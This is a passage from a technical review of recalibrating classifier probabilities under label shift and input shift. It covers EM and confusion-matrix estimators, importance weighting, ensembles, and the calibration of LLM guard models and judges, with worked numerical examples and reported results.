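q(k | x) = p(k | x) · [q(k) / p(k)] · [p(x) / q(x)]

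The last factor is the same for every class, so it disappears when the results are rescaled to add up to one. Write wₖ = q(k) / p(k) for the weight of class k, its target share over its source share. Then

q(k | x) = wₖ · p(k | x) / Σⱼ wⱼ · p(j | x)

Suppose a photograph has a cat probability of 0.731 after temperature scaling. Half of the source animals were cats, but cats make up 20% of the target animals. The weights are 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for cat and 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for dog. Multiplying gives 0.731 × 0.4 = 0.292 for cat and 0.269 × 1.6 = 0.430 for dog, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.405 and 0.595. The prediction changes from cat to dog. With these shares, it stays at cat only if the cat probability before weighting was above 0.8.

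The correction amounts to adding log wₖ to each rescaled logit, so it has the same form as the biases in bias-corrected temperature scaling. Changing the temperature alone can't produce the same correction.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show with a simulation in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* that even an ideal classifier needs the correction. They drew points from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions, one per class, so that they could calculate the exact source probabilities. The classes were equally common in the source data, but the second made up 80% of the target data. Of the target points given a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 of belonging to the second class, about half would have belonged to it if the source probabilities had still been calibrated, but far more did. By the formula above, the true proportion rises from 73% at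 a source probability of 0.4 to 86% at 0.6.

In practice, the developer has recalibrated outputs rather than the true probabilities p(k | x). The derivation still works if those outputs are fully calibrated. An output depends only on the input, so if the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, the distribution of outputs does too. The output vector can therefore replace x in the derivation, and the corrected outputs are fully calibrated on the target data. Confidence calibration isn't enough, because the correction uses every probability in the vector, not just the largest.

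### Estimating the new shares from predicted classes

The simplest way to estimate the new shares is to count how many target inputs the classifier assigns to each class. This is biased because the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose it labels 90% of cats and 20% of dogs as cats, and it labels 34% of the target photographs as cats. If the true cat share is c, then

0.9c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.34

which gives c = 0.14 / 0.7 = 0.20. The cat share is 20%, not 34%. Label shift is what justifies this calculation: if cats and dogs look the same as before, the classifier still mislabels them at the same rates, and the developer can measure those rates on held-out source data.

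The idea is an old one, but Lipton, Wang and Smola popularised it for modern classifiers in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, describe the procedure for K classes:

1. On held-out source data, compute the confusion matrix C, whose entry Cᵢⱼ is the fraction of examples with predicted class i and true class j.
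2. On the target data, compute uᵢ, the fraction of inputs with predicted class i.
3. Solve Cw = u for the weights w, and replace any negative weight with zero.

In the example, with equal source shares, the rows of C are (0.45, 0.10) and (0.05, 0.40), and u is (0.34, 0.66). The solution is w = (0.4, 1.6), the same weights as in the Bayes correction above. A "soft" version of the method averages the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its predicted classes.

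The method works without calibrated probabilities, but C must be invertible. If the classifier labelled cats and dogs as cats equally often, the share of "cat" predictions would be the same whatever the share of cats. When C is only just invertible, small errors in the share of predictions become large errors in the estimated share of cats. With 1,000 target photographs, the 34% in the example has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which becomes 2.1 points for the cat share after dividing by 0.7. For a poor classifier that labelled 55% of cats and 45% of dogs as cats, the divisor would be 0.1 and a similar sampling error would become about 15 points. Regularized Learning under Label Shifts (RLLS), a later variant by Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, limits these errors by pulling the weights towards 1, the value for no shift.

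Correcting for the classifier's mistakes matters a lot when the shift is severe. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 held-out source photographs, Zhang and colleagues found that simply counting predicted classes gave a mean squared error of 0.050 in the weights, compared with 0.004 for RLLS using the same predicted classes.

### Estimating the new shares by expectation-maximisation

The main alternative uses all of the classifier's probabilities. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed it in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002). It applies expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting a model when some of the data is missing, in this case the target labels.

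1. Take the source shares as the first guess at the target shares.
2. Apply the Bayes correction to every target input, using the current guess.
3. Average the corrected probabilities for each class over all target inputs. The averages are the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose the classifier that labels 90% of cats and 20% of dogs as cats outputs only two calibrated probabilities, one for each predicted class. With equal source shares, the probability of a cat is 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.818 for a photograph labelled as a cat and 0.05 / 0.45 = 0.111 for one labelled as a dog. In the target data, 34% of photographs are labelled as cats and 66% as dogs, so the average probability is 0.352, which lowers the guess at the cat share from 50% to 35.2%. The next three rounds lower it to 28.3%, 24.9% and 23.0%, and it eventually settles at 20%, the same answer as before.

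EM looks for the shares under which the target inputs are most likely. That means maximising

Σₓ log Σₖ q(k) · p(k | x) / p(k)

where the outer sum runs over the target inputs. Alexandari and colleagues prove that this function of the shares is concave, so EM can't get stuck on a false peak, and a standard convex optimiser would also work. Each round needs only the classifier's outputs, so it costs no more for large photographs than for small ones.

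### Why the estimate depends on calibration

EM treats the classifier's probabilities as the true ones, so any miscalibration carries over into the estimated shares. Garg, Wu and colleagues, in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020), a paper that predates PULSE, give a two-class example in which the size of this error is easy to calculate. Suppose the two classes are equally common in the source data, the classifier is right on a share a of each class, and its confidence is always h. If the true cat share in the target data is c, their result implies that EM overestimates it by

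(1 − 2c)(h − a) / (2h − 1)

If a classifier is overconfident, with 80% accuracy and 90% confidence, the estimated cat share is 27.5% when the true share is 20%. If the same classifier is underconfident, with 70% confidence, the estimate is 5%. The error grows with the miscalibration and the size of the shift, and more target data doesn't reduce it. The confusion-matrix method avoids this error because it measures the 80% accuracy directly.

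Alexandari and colleagues tested how much calibration helps in practice. They created artificial shifts in MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by resampling the test images. In most of these experiments, they drew the target class proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls the severity of the shift. At 0.1, their most severe setting, a typical draw for ten classes gives one class over 40% of the data and several classes almost none. They ran 100 experiments per setting on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using ten networks with ten random draws each. They also used retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease, changing the share of healthy eyes from 73% to either 50% or 90%.

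The table shows some of their results, measured by the median squared error of the estimated weights. The soft version of RLLS represents the confusion-matrix methods. The CIFAR results are for the most severe shift, and the retinal results are for the case where 90% of the eyes are healthy.

| Calibration on source data | CIFAR-10, EM | CIFAR-10, RLLS | CIFAR-100, EM | CIFAR-100, RLLS | Retinal, EM | Retinal, RLLS |
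|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0080 | 0.0009 | 1.716 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.024 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0069 | 0.0009 | 0.305 | 0.227 | 0.053 | 0.021 |
| Temperature scaling with class biases | 0.0002 | 0.0009 | 0.116 | 0.236 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| Vector scaling | 0.0002 | 0.0009 | 0.086 | 0.224 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

Without calibration, EM was worse than RLLS on all three datasets, and temperature scaling did not change this. Adding class biases reduced EM's error on CIFAR-10 by a factor of about 36 compared with no calibration, and made EM better than RLLS on all three. Calibration made little difference to RLLS.

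The pattern has exceptions. Under the mildest shift on CIFAR-100, with 10,000 examples, RLLS had a lower error than EM even after calibration with biases (0.073 versus 0.088). When the share of healthy eyes fell to 50%, EM was better than RLLS even without calibration, and adding biases barely improved EM.

Better estimates also made the corrected predictions more accurate. With 50% healthy eyes and 1,500 examples, the Bayes correction raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points without calibration, 2.7 with temperature scaling and 4.6 with class biases. On CIFAR-100, the reported gain was about 21 points even under the mildest shift, where CIFAR-10 gained less than one, so something besides the change in class proportions probably contributed.

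The biases matter because EM depends on averages. Suppose a classifier's average cat probability is 0.55 on source data in which half the animals are cats. If EM starts from a source share of 50%, it will estimate an increase in cats even when nothing has changed. Class biases remove this discrepancy on the calibration set. Another remedy is to use the average prediction, 55%, as the source share. Alexandari and colleagues prove that EM returns the original shares when there is no shift only if the source shares are defined this way. They also found that EM could do more harm than good when the source shares came from label counts and the calibration lacked class biases.

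Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in their experiments. Label counts gave better estimates than average predictions when classifiers were uncalibrated or calibrated with weaker methods. The disagreement is unresolved, but it matters much less after calibration with class biases, which makes the two versions nearly equal.

### Conditions for a consistent estimate

Garg and colleagues prove that the EM estimate converges to the true weights as the target data grow if the classifier is fully calibrated on the source data and its soft confusion matrix is invertible. In the two-class example above, calibration is also necessary. A weaker, marginal form of calibration doesn't guarantee convergence.

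With finite data and imperfect calibration, the error in the weights has an upper bound that is the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of target inputs, and the second is proportional to the calibration error on the source data. Collecting more unlabelled photographs therefore reduces only the first term. Both terms are larger when the classifier's outputs separate the classes poorly.

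Full calibration is hard to check with more than a few classes. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe the resulting gap between theory and practice as "somewhat circular": the confusion-matrix methods have guarantees under mild conditions, but EM tends to work better in experiments, and its guarantee assumes calibration, which is hard to ensure. Garg and colleagues used temperature scaling with class biases as a substitute for full calibration in their experiments.

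Their analysis also explains why EM does better once the probabilities are good. A confusion matrix is a crude form of calibration. It replaces each output with the class frequencies among source examples that have the same predicted class, so cat probabilities of 0.99 and 0.55 might both become, say, 0.818. When Garg and colleagues gave EM these crude probabilities, it did no better than the confusion-matrix method. With finer probabilities, its mean squared error was between 2 and 10 times lower, depending on the shift. The advantage comes from the information in the probabilities, not from maximising the likelihood. Garg and colleagues also showed that the error falls steadily as the number of calibration bins grows, but they used simulated data for which they knew the true probabilities. With a limited source dataset, too many bins would overfit.

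### Guarantees for corrected bins

Podkopaev and Ramdas approach the problem of guarantees differently, by applying the Bayes correction to class frequencies estimated by histogram binning on labelled source data. If 73.1% of the source photographs in a bin show cats, for instance, the corrected frequency with weights of 0.4 and 1.6 is again 0.405. The correction is exact for bins, even if the original classifier was not calibrated, because label shift also leaves the share of each class that falls into each bin unchanged. The only errors come from estimating the source frequencies and the weights.

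They bound the resulting error in each bin, summed over the classes. Let κ be the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest nonzero one. Then

target error ≤ 2κ · (source error) + 2 · (largest error in a weight) / (smallest nonzero weight)

This guarantee makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but it can be very loose. With two classes and 10,000 calibration examples in ten equal bins, the bound for the source data puts every estimated cat frequency within about 0.06 of the truth, with 95% confidence. If the weights are 0.4 and 1.6, κ is 4 and the bound for the target data is eight times as large, so it allows an error of about 0.46 even when the weights are known exactly. With more classes, the number of bins needed to cover all possible output vectors soon becomes impractical.

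In the two-class simulation, the corrected bins were almost perfectly calibrated on the target data, much better than this worst case suggests. Estimated weights worked nearly as well as the true ones. Uncorrected bins were clearly miscalibrated. Podkopaev and Ramdas also adapt conformal prediction to label shift. This method outputs a set of labels instead of probabilities.

A few target labels can help too. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, study two-class problems with many labelled source examples but few labelled target ones. They recommend calibrating on the source data first, then using the target labels only to adjust for the new class proportions. According to their bounds, getting the mean squared error of the recalibrated probabilities below r takes on the order of 1/r target labels with this approach, compared with 1/r^1.5 for recalibrating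 from scratch. For r = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 100 labels instead of 1,000.

### Measuring calibration without target labels

A developer who has corrected the probabilities will want to check them, but measuring calibration error normally requires labels. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, showed how to avoid this under label shift. For each class and each bin of outputs, they estimate the target frequency of the class as

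wₖ · (fraction of source examples that are in the bin and belong to class k) / (fraction of target inputs in the bin)

Suppose 10% of the source photographs have a cat probability of 0.731, and 73.1% of those show cats. Photographs of cats with this output then make up 7.31% of all source photographs and, with a weight of 0.4, should make up 2.92% of the target photographs. If 7.23% of the target photographs have this output, about 40.5% of them show cats, and the uncorrected output is too high by 0.326. The calculation uses target inputs but no target labels. The 2023 paper also derives an estimate of the result's variance.

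The estimate is consistent (it approaches the true calibration error as the data grow) if the estimated weights are also consistent. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues tested it in *LaSCal* (2024) on tissue images with and without tumours. Their source data had five images without a tumour for every one with a tumour, and they varied the target data until images with tumours outnumbered those without by four to one. The estimate stayed close to the error computed from labels, though it became more variable as the shift grew. It was least accurate with only 1,000 examples each from the source and target data, and it tended to be too high there.

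LaSCal then chooses the temperature that minimises the estimated classwise calibration error on the unlabelled target data, rather than log loss on labelled source data. Because it fits only a temperature, it can't lower a cat probability of 0.731 below 0.5, so it can't reach 0.405.

Popordanoska and colleagues compared LaSCal with six other calibration methods and concluded that it either outperforms them or is competitive with them. LaSCal had the lowest average error on only one of the four datasets but was close to the best on the other three. Calibration with class biases followed by EM had slightly lower error on CIFAR-10 (4.39 versus 4.63, in hundredths) and Amazon reviews (3.05 versus 3.38), and a method designed for input shift had very slightly lower error on wildlife photographs.

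The exception was CIFAR-100, where LaSCal had an error of 5.87, compared with 25.13 for the next best method. This result may be less impressive than it looks, because the target classes were balanced. A classifier that gave every class a probability of 1% would have had no classwise calibration error, and very high temperatures push the outputs towards those uniform probabilities. Popordanoska and colleagues noticed that LaSCal's temperature was much higher than those of related methods, which they tentatively attributed to the optimisation. Unlike calibration error, log loss would penalise near-uniform probabilities for being uninformative.

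### Updating the shares one prediction at a time

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed incremental prior update, a method that relies less on calibration than EM does. It starts from the target inputs on which the classifier is most confident. To decide how many to include, it measures how often the classifier recognises each class on held-out source data and takes the lowest of these rates. If that rate is 80%, the method accepts the most confident 80% of the target predictions and counts the predicted classes to get a first estimate of the class shares.

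The incremental method then goes through the remaining inputs from the most to the least confident. For each one, it applies the Bayes correction with the current shares, adds the new predicted class to the count and updates the shares. A final pass corrects the probabilities for every target input with the resulting shares and counts the predicted classes again. EM averages the full class probabilities, so it is sensitive to their exact values, whereas the incremental method needs only the top class to be right after each correction.

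On CIFAR-10 under severe shift, with 2,500 held-out source photographs and calibration that included class biases, the average squared error of the weights was 0.0021 for the incremental method, 0.0032 for EM and 0.0047 for RLLS. Without calibration, RLLS had the lowest error, at 0.0053, compared with 0.0126 for the incremental method and 0.0141 for EM. On MNIST, the incremental method often improved only slightly on EM, and after plain temperature scaling it was slightly worse. These results come from two standard datasets with artificial shifts, and Zhang and colleagues don't prove that the estimate converges. They argue that the confident predictions should be almost entirely correct, but this is an empirical regularity that a badly overconfident classifier could violate.

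They also found that, under severe shift, the Bayes correction itself slightly raised accuracy but considerably lowered average recall (the share of each class that the classifier recognises, averaged over the classes). They conclude that current ways of adapting a classifier are not consistently effective. But even a perfect correction can be expected to lower recall for rare classes. When cats make up 20% of the photographs, every photograph with an original cat probability between 0.5 and 0.8 now gets the label dog, and some of those photographs show cats. If missing a cat is especially harmful, the developer can keep the corrected probabilities and require less than 0.5 before predicting cat.

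### When a new class arrives

All of these methods assume that every target input belongs to a known class. For a new class, the source share p(k) is zero, so the weight q(k) / p(k) is undefined. Alexandari and colleagues leave such classes out of the calculation, and Popordanoska and colleagues state that their target data contain no new classes. None of the experiments described above included new classes either, but simple arithmetic shows what effect such classes would have.

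Suppose the target data consist of 18% cats, 72% dogs and 10% foxes. Cats are still 20% of the known animals, and the classifier still labels 90% of cats and 20% of dogs as cats, but it also labels every fox as a cat. The share of photographs that it labels as cats is

0.9 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.406

The developer doesn't know about the foxes and solves 0.9c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.406, which gives a cat share of 29.4%. EM converges to the same figure if it uses the two calibrated outputs from before. If the classifier labelled every fox as a dog, the error would go the other way and the estimate would be 15.1%.

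When the calculation goes wrong, its results still look valid. There are as many unknown shares as equations, so any share of "cat" predictions between 20% and 90% matches some valid mixture of cats and dogs. The likelihood that EM maximises still has a peak, and the corrected probabilities still add up to one. Estimating the share of a new class as well requires further assumptions about how it differs from the known ones.

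The wrong shares also distort the predictions for the known classes. With an estimated cat share of 29.4%, the photograph with a cat probability of 0.731 gets a corrected probability of 0.531 instead of 0.405, so the prediction changes from dog back to cat. Even 0.405 would be correct only if we assume the animal is a cat or a dog.

The label-free estimate of calibration error doesn't reveal the problem either. For photographs that the classifier labels as cats, the correction based on the 29.4% gives a cat probability of 0.652. With the same wrong weights, the formula of Popordanoska and colleagues gives an estimated cat frequency of 0.5886 × 0.45 / 0.406, which is also 0.652. The estimated calibration error is therefore zero, but only 40% of these photographs show cats, while 35% show dogs and 25% show foxes.

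Labelling a random sample of target photographs would quickly expose the error. With 50 photographs, the chance of finding no fox would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

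## When the inputs change but the classes stay the same

A classifier fitted mostly on daylight photographs of cats and dogs will probably make more mistakes on photographs taken at night. Its confidence tends to fall less than its accuracy, so it becomes overconfident even if cats and dogs are as common as before. A calibration map fitted on daylight photographs doesn't prevent this. To correct it, a developer needs either some labelled target data or an assumption about how the target data differ from the source data.

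### Why harder data need a different temperature

Strict input shift can harm calibration even though the probability of each label given the input stays the same. If a classifier's outputs equalled the true probabilities for every input, it would stay calibrated for any mix of inputs. But real classifiers give the same output to inputs with different true probabilities, and calibration only makes that output match their average, which can change when the mix of inputs changes.

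Take the calibration set in which every photograph has logits (2, 0) or (0, 2), and suppose that 90% of the photographs date from daytime and 10% from night. If the classifier is right about 75% of the daytime photographs and 56% of the night-time ones, its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.56 = 0.731

and a temperature of 2 is correct. In target data with 80% night-time photographs, accuracy falls to 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.56 = 0.598, but the confidence is still 0.731. The correct temperature is now about 5.

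*Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (Zou, Deng and Zheng, 2023) showed on ImageNet that calibration depends on the difficulty of the calibration set, defined as the number of wrong predictions divided by the number of right ones. Wrong predictions have a much higher log loss, so a set with a larger share of them tends to produce a higher temperature. The ordinary calibration photographs had a difficulty of 0.27, or 79% accuracy. Zou and colleagues resampled them into easier and harder sets, fitted a calibration map on each, and tested every map on the same ordinary photographs. Calibration was good when a set's difficulty was close to the original 0.27 and worsened as the gap grew.

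Difficulty is another way of expressing accuracy, and unlabelled inputs don't reveal it. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, gives a short proof. Suppose every target input looks the same to the grader, and either 25% or 75% of the answers are correct. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so a method that uses no target labels must output the same probability in both, and it will be wrong by 0.25 or more in at least one of them. Such a method therefore has to assume something about how labels depend on inputs.

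### Importance weighting

Strict input shift supplies an assumption of this kind, and importance weighting makes use of it. Give each labelled source example the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

which is how much more common its input is in the target data than in the source data. For any calibration map, the average loss on the target data then equals the weighted average loss on the source data:

average of loss over q = average of w(x) · loss over p

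With enough data, minimising the weighted log loss on the calibration set is therefore as good as fitting the map on labelled target data. The weights play the same role as those for label shift, but there is one per input instead of one per class.

In the day-and-night example, daytime photographs get the weight 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22 and night-time ones get 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. The weighted accuracy on the calibration set is 0.598, so the weighted fit gives the correct temperature of about 5 without using any target labels.

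The method depends on two conditions:

- The probability of each label given the input must be the same in both datasets, q(y | x) = p(y | x). This fails if, for instance, two organisations define "harmful" differently and so label the same text differently.
- The source data must cover the target data, which means that p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is. If the calibration set has no night-time photographs, there is nothing to give extra weight to.

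Weighting also works less well when the calibration set has few of the inputs that receive large weights. If the set has 1,000 photographs and the 100 taken at night carry 80% of the total weight, the weighted set is equivalent to only about 155 equally weighted photographs by a standard formula, (Σw)² / Σw².

Developers rarely know the weights, so they estimate them by training a second classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If this classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input a probability c of coming from the target data, the estimated weight is c / (1 − c), so an input with c = 0.8 gets a weight of 4.

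Afrin and Shihab tested the method on graders that output a probability that an answer is correct. They measured the Brier score as the squared error of that single probability, which is half the value given by the two-class formula. In an artificial shift designed to make ordinary Platt scaling fail, estimated weights lowered the score from 0.324 to 0.256, about the same as the true weights (0.257). In a milder artificial shift, weighting made no difference because the unweighted map already fitted well.

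Weighting also left the score unchanged, at 0.362, when the graders moved between real tasks, such as from mathematics to programming. The second classifier separated source questions from target questions almost perfectly, and after the usual clipping of extreme values, the weights were nearly equal. Afrin and Shihab conclude that the source questions did not cover the target questions, at least when questions are described by the words they contain. They trained the second classifier on only about 40 questions per pair of tasks, without cross-fitting, so overfitting may have made the tasks look more separate than they are.

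### Temperature scaling on corrupted data

The best-known evidence that source calibration doesn't hold when inputs shift comes from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained networks on clean data and tested them on increasingly distorted versions of it. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each. For a click-prediction dataset of 37 million online advertisements, they replaced more and more of the categorical values with random ones.

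The comparison included temperature scaling and several methods that average many predictions. The ensemble averaged the predictions of ten networks trained separately from different random starting points. Dropout used one network but switched off random parts of it for each prediction. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE across the shifted datasets, in per cent.

| Data | | Uncalibrated | Temperature | Dropout | Ensemble |
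|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | median | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | upper quartile | 28.8 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | median | 10.2 | 7.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet | upper quartile | 16.4 | 12.9 | 10.9 | 5.3 |
| Advertisements | median | 9.7 | 11.3 | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| Advertisements | upper quartile | 13.5 | 14.9 | 11.6 | 14.1 |

Temperature scaling still helped on the images, but it did much worse than the ensemble under the more harmful corruptions. On the advertisements, it was worse than no calibration, including when measured by Brier score.

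The ensemble probably does better because separately trained networks make similar predictions on familiar inputs and different ones on unfamiliar inputs. If one network gives a blurred photograph 0.95 for cat and another gives it 0.95 for dog, the average is 0.5 for each. A fixed temperature can't adjust to the input in this way. The ensemble's larger total size doesn't seem to explain its advantage, since a single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. Five networks provided most of the benefit, but all five have to run for every prediction. On rotated and displaced handwritten digits, a Bayesian method did better than ensembles, but Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on larger datasets.

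Importance weighting would not have corrected the temperature here. A calibration set of clean photographs contains few or no heavily blurred ones, so the source data don't cover the target data.

### Estimating difficulty from confidence

Zou and colleagues try to adapt the map to the target data by using average confidence as a rough guide to difficulty. Their method, the adaptive calibrator ensemble, combines two calibration maps for a single network. They fit one on the ordinary calibration set and the other on a hard subset of it, with ten wrong predictions for every right one. For temperature scaling, the combined temperature is given by

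1/T = α / T₁ + (1 − α) / T₂

where T₁ is the ordinary temperature, T₂ is the one from the hard subset, and α is the average confidence on the target data divided by the average confidence on the calibration set. With T₁ = 2 and T₂ = 10, a fall in average confidence from 0.8 to 0.6 gives α = 0.75 and T = 2.5.

For a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, this reduced the ECE of temperature scaling from 15.8% to 10.4% on sketches and from 10.5% to 6.7% on artistic renditions of the same classes. On a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, the ECE fell from 4.4% to 3.6%. Calibration on the source data hardly changed, because α is close to 1 there.

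The method's weakness is that it infers difficulty from average confidence, which itself becomes unreliable. On photographs that other researchers had selected because a similar network misclassified them, average confidence stayed too high, so α did too, and ECE fell only from 42.6% to 38.1%. Zou and colleagues note that their α is further from the best value on very difficult data, and that the method may not help much where confidence is a poor indicator of the shift.

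### Natural shifts and unrelated images

Artificial corruptions are easy to produce, but results on them don't always carry over to the changes that occur in use. The strongest evidence on natural shifts is a comparison of 420 models by Roschewitz and colleagues. Four of its eight tasks are medical: mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different staining, and chest X-rays and retinal photographs from different institutions. The other four involve wildlife cameras in new places, drawings and sketches in place of photographs, and (in two tasks) unfamiliar subgroups of familiar classes. For each task, the researchers trained six network designs from scratch and fine-tuned four or five foundation models, using five training losses for each model.

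They also fitted ordinary calibration maps with the unrelated texture pictures that they used as outliers for energy-based calibration, even when the task was to read mammograms. An outlier has no correct class, so they gave it the target probability 1/K for every class. With rₖ for the recalibrated probability of class k, the map then minimises

Σ over source examples of −log r_y + Σ over outliers of −(1/K) Σₖ log rₖ

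where r_y is the probability of the true class. The second sum is smallest when every outlier gets equal probabilities, so outliers on which the classifier is confident push the temperature up.

Suppose, for example, that we add 100 outliers, also with logits (2, 0) or (0, 2), to the 1,000 calibration photographs, 731 of which the classifier gets right. With two classes, each outlier counts as half a right prediction and half a wrong one, so the best confidence is (731 + 50) / 1,100 = 0.710, and the temperature rises from 2 to 2.23. Overconfidence falls from 0.133 to 0.112 on the night-time target data, where accuracy is 0.598, but the classifier becomes underconfident by 0.021 on source data.

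In the experiments with single models, maps fitted with outliers gave the best calibration on shifted data across all eight tasks, whether measured by ECE or the Brier score. Calibration on source data often got worse, sometimes substantially. The number of outliers mattered, but how closely they resembled the task's own images did not seem to. Using about 10% as many outliers as calibration examples gave a good compromise between source and shifted data for most tasks and maps, and Roschewitz and colleagues used this figure throughout.

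Energy-based calibration had achieved excellent results on artificial corruptions, but its competitors were fitted without outliers. When Roschewitz and colleagues fitted the other methods with the same outliers, they found no significant differences between the methods. Plain temperature scaling with outliers was at least as good as energy-based calibration and the most consistent across tasks. For fine-tuned foundation models, it had the best calibration averaged over source and shifted data on six of the eight tasks. The advantage of energy-based calibration therefore seems to come mostly from the outliers, not the energy.

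Density-aware calibration, which sets the temperature by distance from the training data, helped considerably on the mammograms, had little effect on several other tasks, and made calibration under shift worse for some maps on the tissue slides. It assumes that predictions are less reliable on distant inputs, which is plausible, but distances between a network's features may reflect a harmless change in staining as well as a real increase in difficulty.

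Ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models on both source and shifted data. However, outliers often made the ensembles' calibration worse on shifted data, and even more so on source data. Averaging already lowers confidence when the models disagree, so raising each model's temperature may lower it too much. Applying ordinary temperature scaling to each model before averaging worked best on shifted data. Scaling after averaging was often better on source data but worse on shifted data. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models had the lowest errors overall.

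Four of the eight tasks also involved a change in class proportions, so the results don't isolate strict input shift. More importantly, every test image belonged to a known class. Roschewitz and colleagues used the texture images only to fit the map and did not test whether a classifier could recognise a new class. The fitted map has no output for an unknown class, so it divides all the probability among the known classes, even for an outlier.

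### Guard models

Language models also serve as classifiers. A guard model, for instance, labels users' prompts to a chatbot, or the chatbot's replies, as safe or unsafe. Its probabilities come from applying the softmax to the logits of the two label words. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine open guard models on 12 benchmarks.

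Most of the models were overconfident. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for replies, at 11.4%. On prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training, WildGuard's ECE was 34.9%, even though its F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, was high at 92.8%. Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the replies. For the first version of Llama-Guard, ECE ranged from 10.5% to 49.4% across ten chatbots, though there may be too few replies from some of them for precise estimates.

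To test temperature scaling, Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each guard model on one small benchmark and applied it to all the others. For prompts, the first Llama-Guard's ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on the benchmark used for fitting, but its average on the other six prompt benchmarks fell only from 29.8% to 29.1%. On those six benchmarks, average ECE improved for three of the six models that screen prompts and got worse for the other three, always by less than one percentage point. For replies, temperature scaling lowered average ECE for eight of the nine models, usually by 0.5 to 3.5 points. The exception was MD-Judge, which was the best calibrated before scaling. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) add in their ICLR slides that calibration data from the target domain give a better temperature.

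Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. The developer runs the model on an input without content, such as a single space, and divides each label's probability for a real prompt by its probability for that input. The first Llama-Guard gave a space a 75.5% probability of being safe. If it gives a real prompt 60% for safe and 40% for unsafe, the corrected values are 0.60 / 0.755 = 0.79 and 0.40 / 0.245 = 1.63, which rescale to 33% safe and 67% unsafe.

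This lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six models, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard was 99.5% certain that a space was safe, so the correction pushed every real prompt strongly towards "unsafe". That reduced its ECE from 6.3% to 0.1% on a benchmark of harmful requests, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. On replies, the correction made seven of the nine models worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that a single space is a poor stand-in for the context there, because a reply also comes with the prompt that led to it.

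### Language models as judges

In a September 2026 audit, Afrin and Shihab studied the same question for judges, the language models that grade other models' answers. They tested 13 judges on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and summarisation. For each judge, they fitted a map on 24 answers from one task and tested it on 24 answers from another. The main experiment used eight of the judges, for 448 combinations of judge, source task and target task. The average Brier score before calibration was 0.414. The table shows how much different maps changed the score and how often they made it worse.

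| Map | Labels used for fitting | Change in Brier score | Combinations made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | one source task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | one source task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | one source task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 answers from the target task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 answers from the target task | −0.171 | 9% |

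Platt scaling has a slope and a constant term, and the constant depends on how often answers were correct in the source task. In a fifth of the fits, the slope was almost zero, so the map gave every answer nearly the same probability, roughly the source accuracy. If 90% of the mathematics answers were correct, such a map would also give programming answers a probability of about 0.9. Temperature scaling has no constant term, so it can only move probabilities towards or away from 0.5, which is safer when the judges are badly overconfident.

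Even after temperature scaling, the average Brier score was close to the 0.25 that a judge would get by answering 0.5 every time. It was 0.267 when the scaling was fitted on a source task and 0.243 when it was fitted with target labels. For four more capable judges, whose average score was 0.299 before calibration, Platt scaling on a source task made scores slightly worse on average and worsened them in 55% of the combinations, but fitting it on 16 target answers still helped.

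Similar accuracy of the judged answers in the source and target tasks does not reliably show that a map will transfer. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a probability of 0.25 and half 0.75, and these probabilities are calibrated in the source task. If 75% of the low-scoring answers and 25% of the high-scoring ones are correct in the target task, accuracy is still 50%, but every probability is wrong by 0.5. In the main experiment, the accuracy gap between tasks had a correlation of 0.25 with the harm done by Platt scaling (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55). With answers from a different language model, the correlation was 0.09. Measuring the gap also requires target labels, which Afrin and Shihab recommend using to fit a temperature instead.

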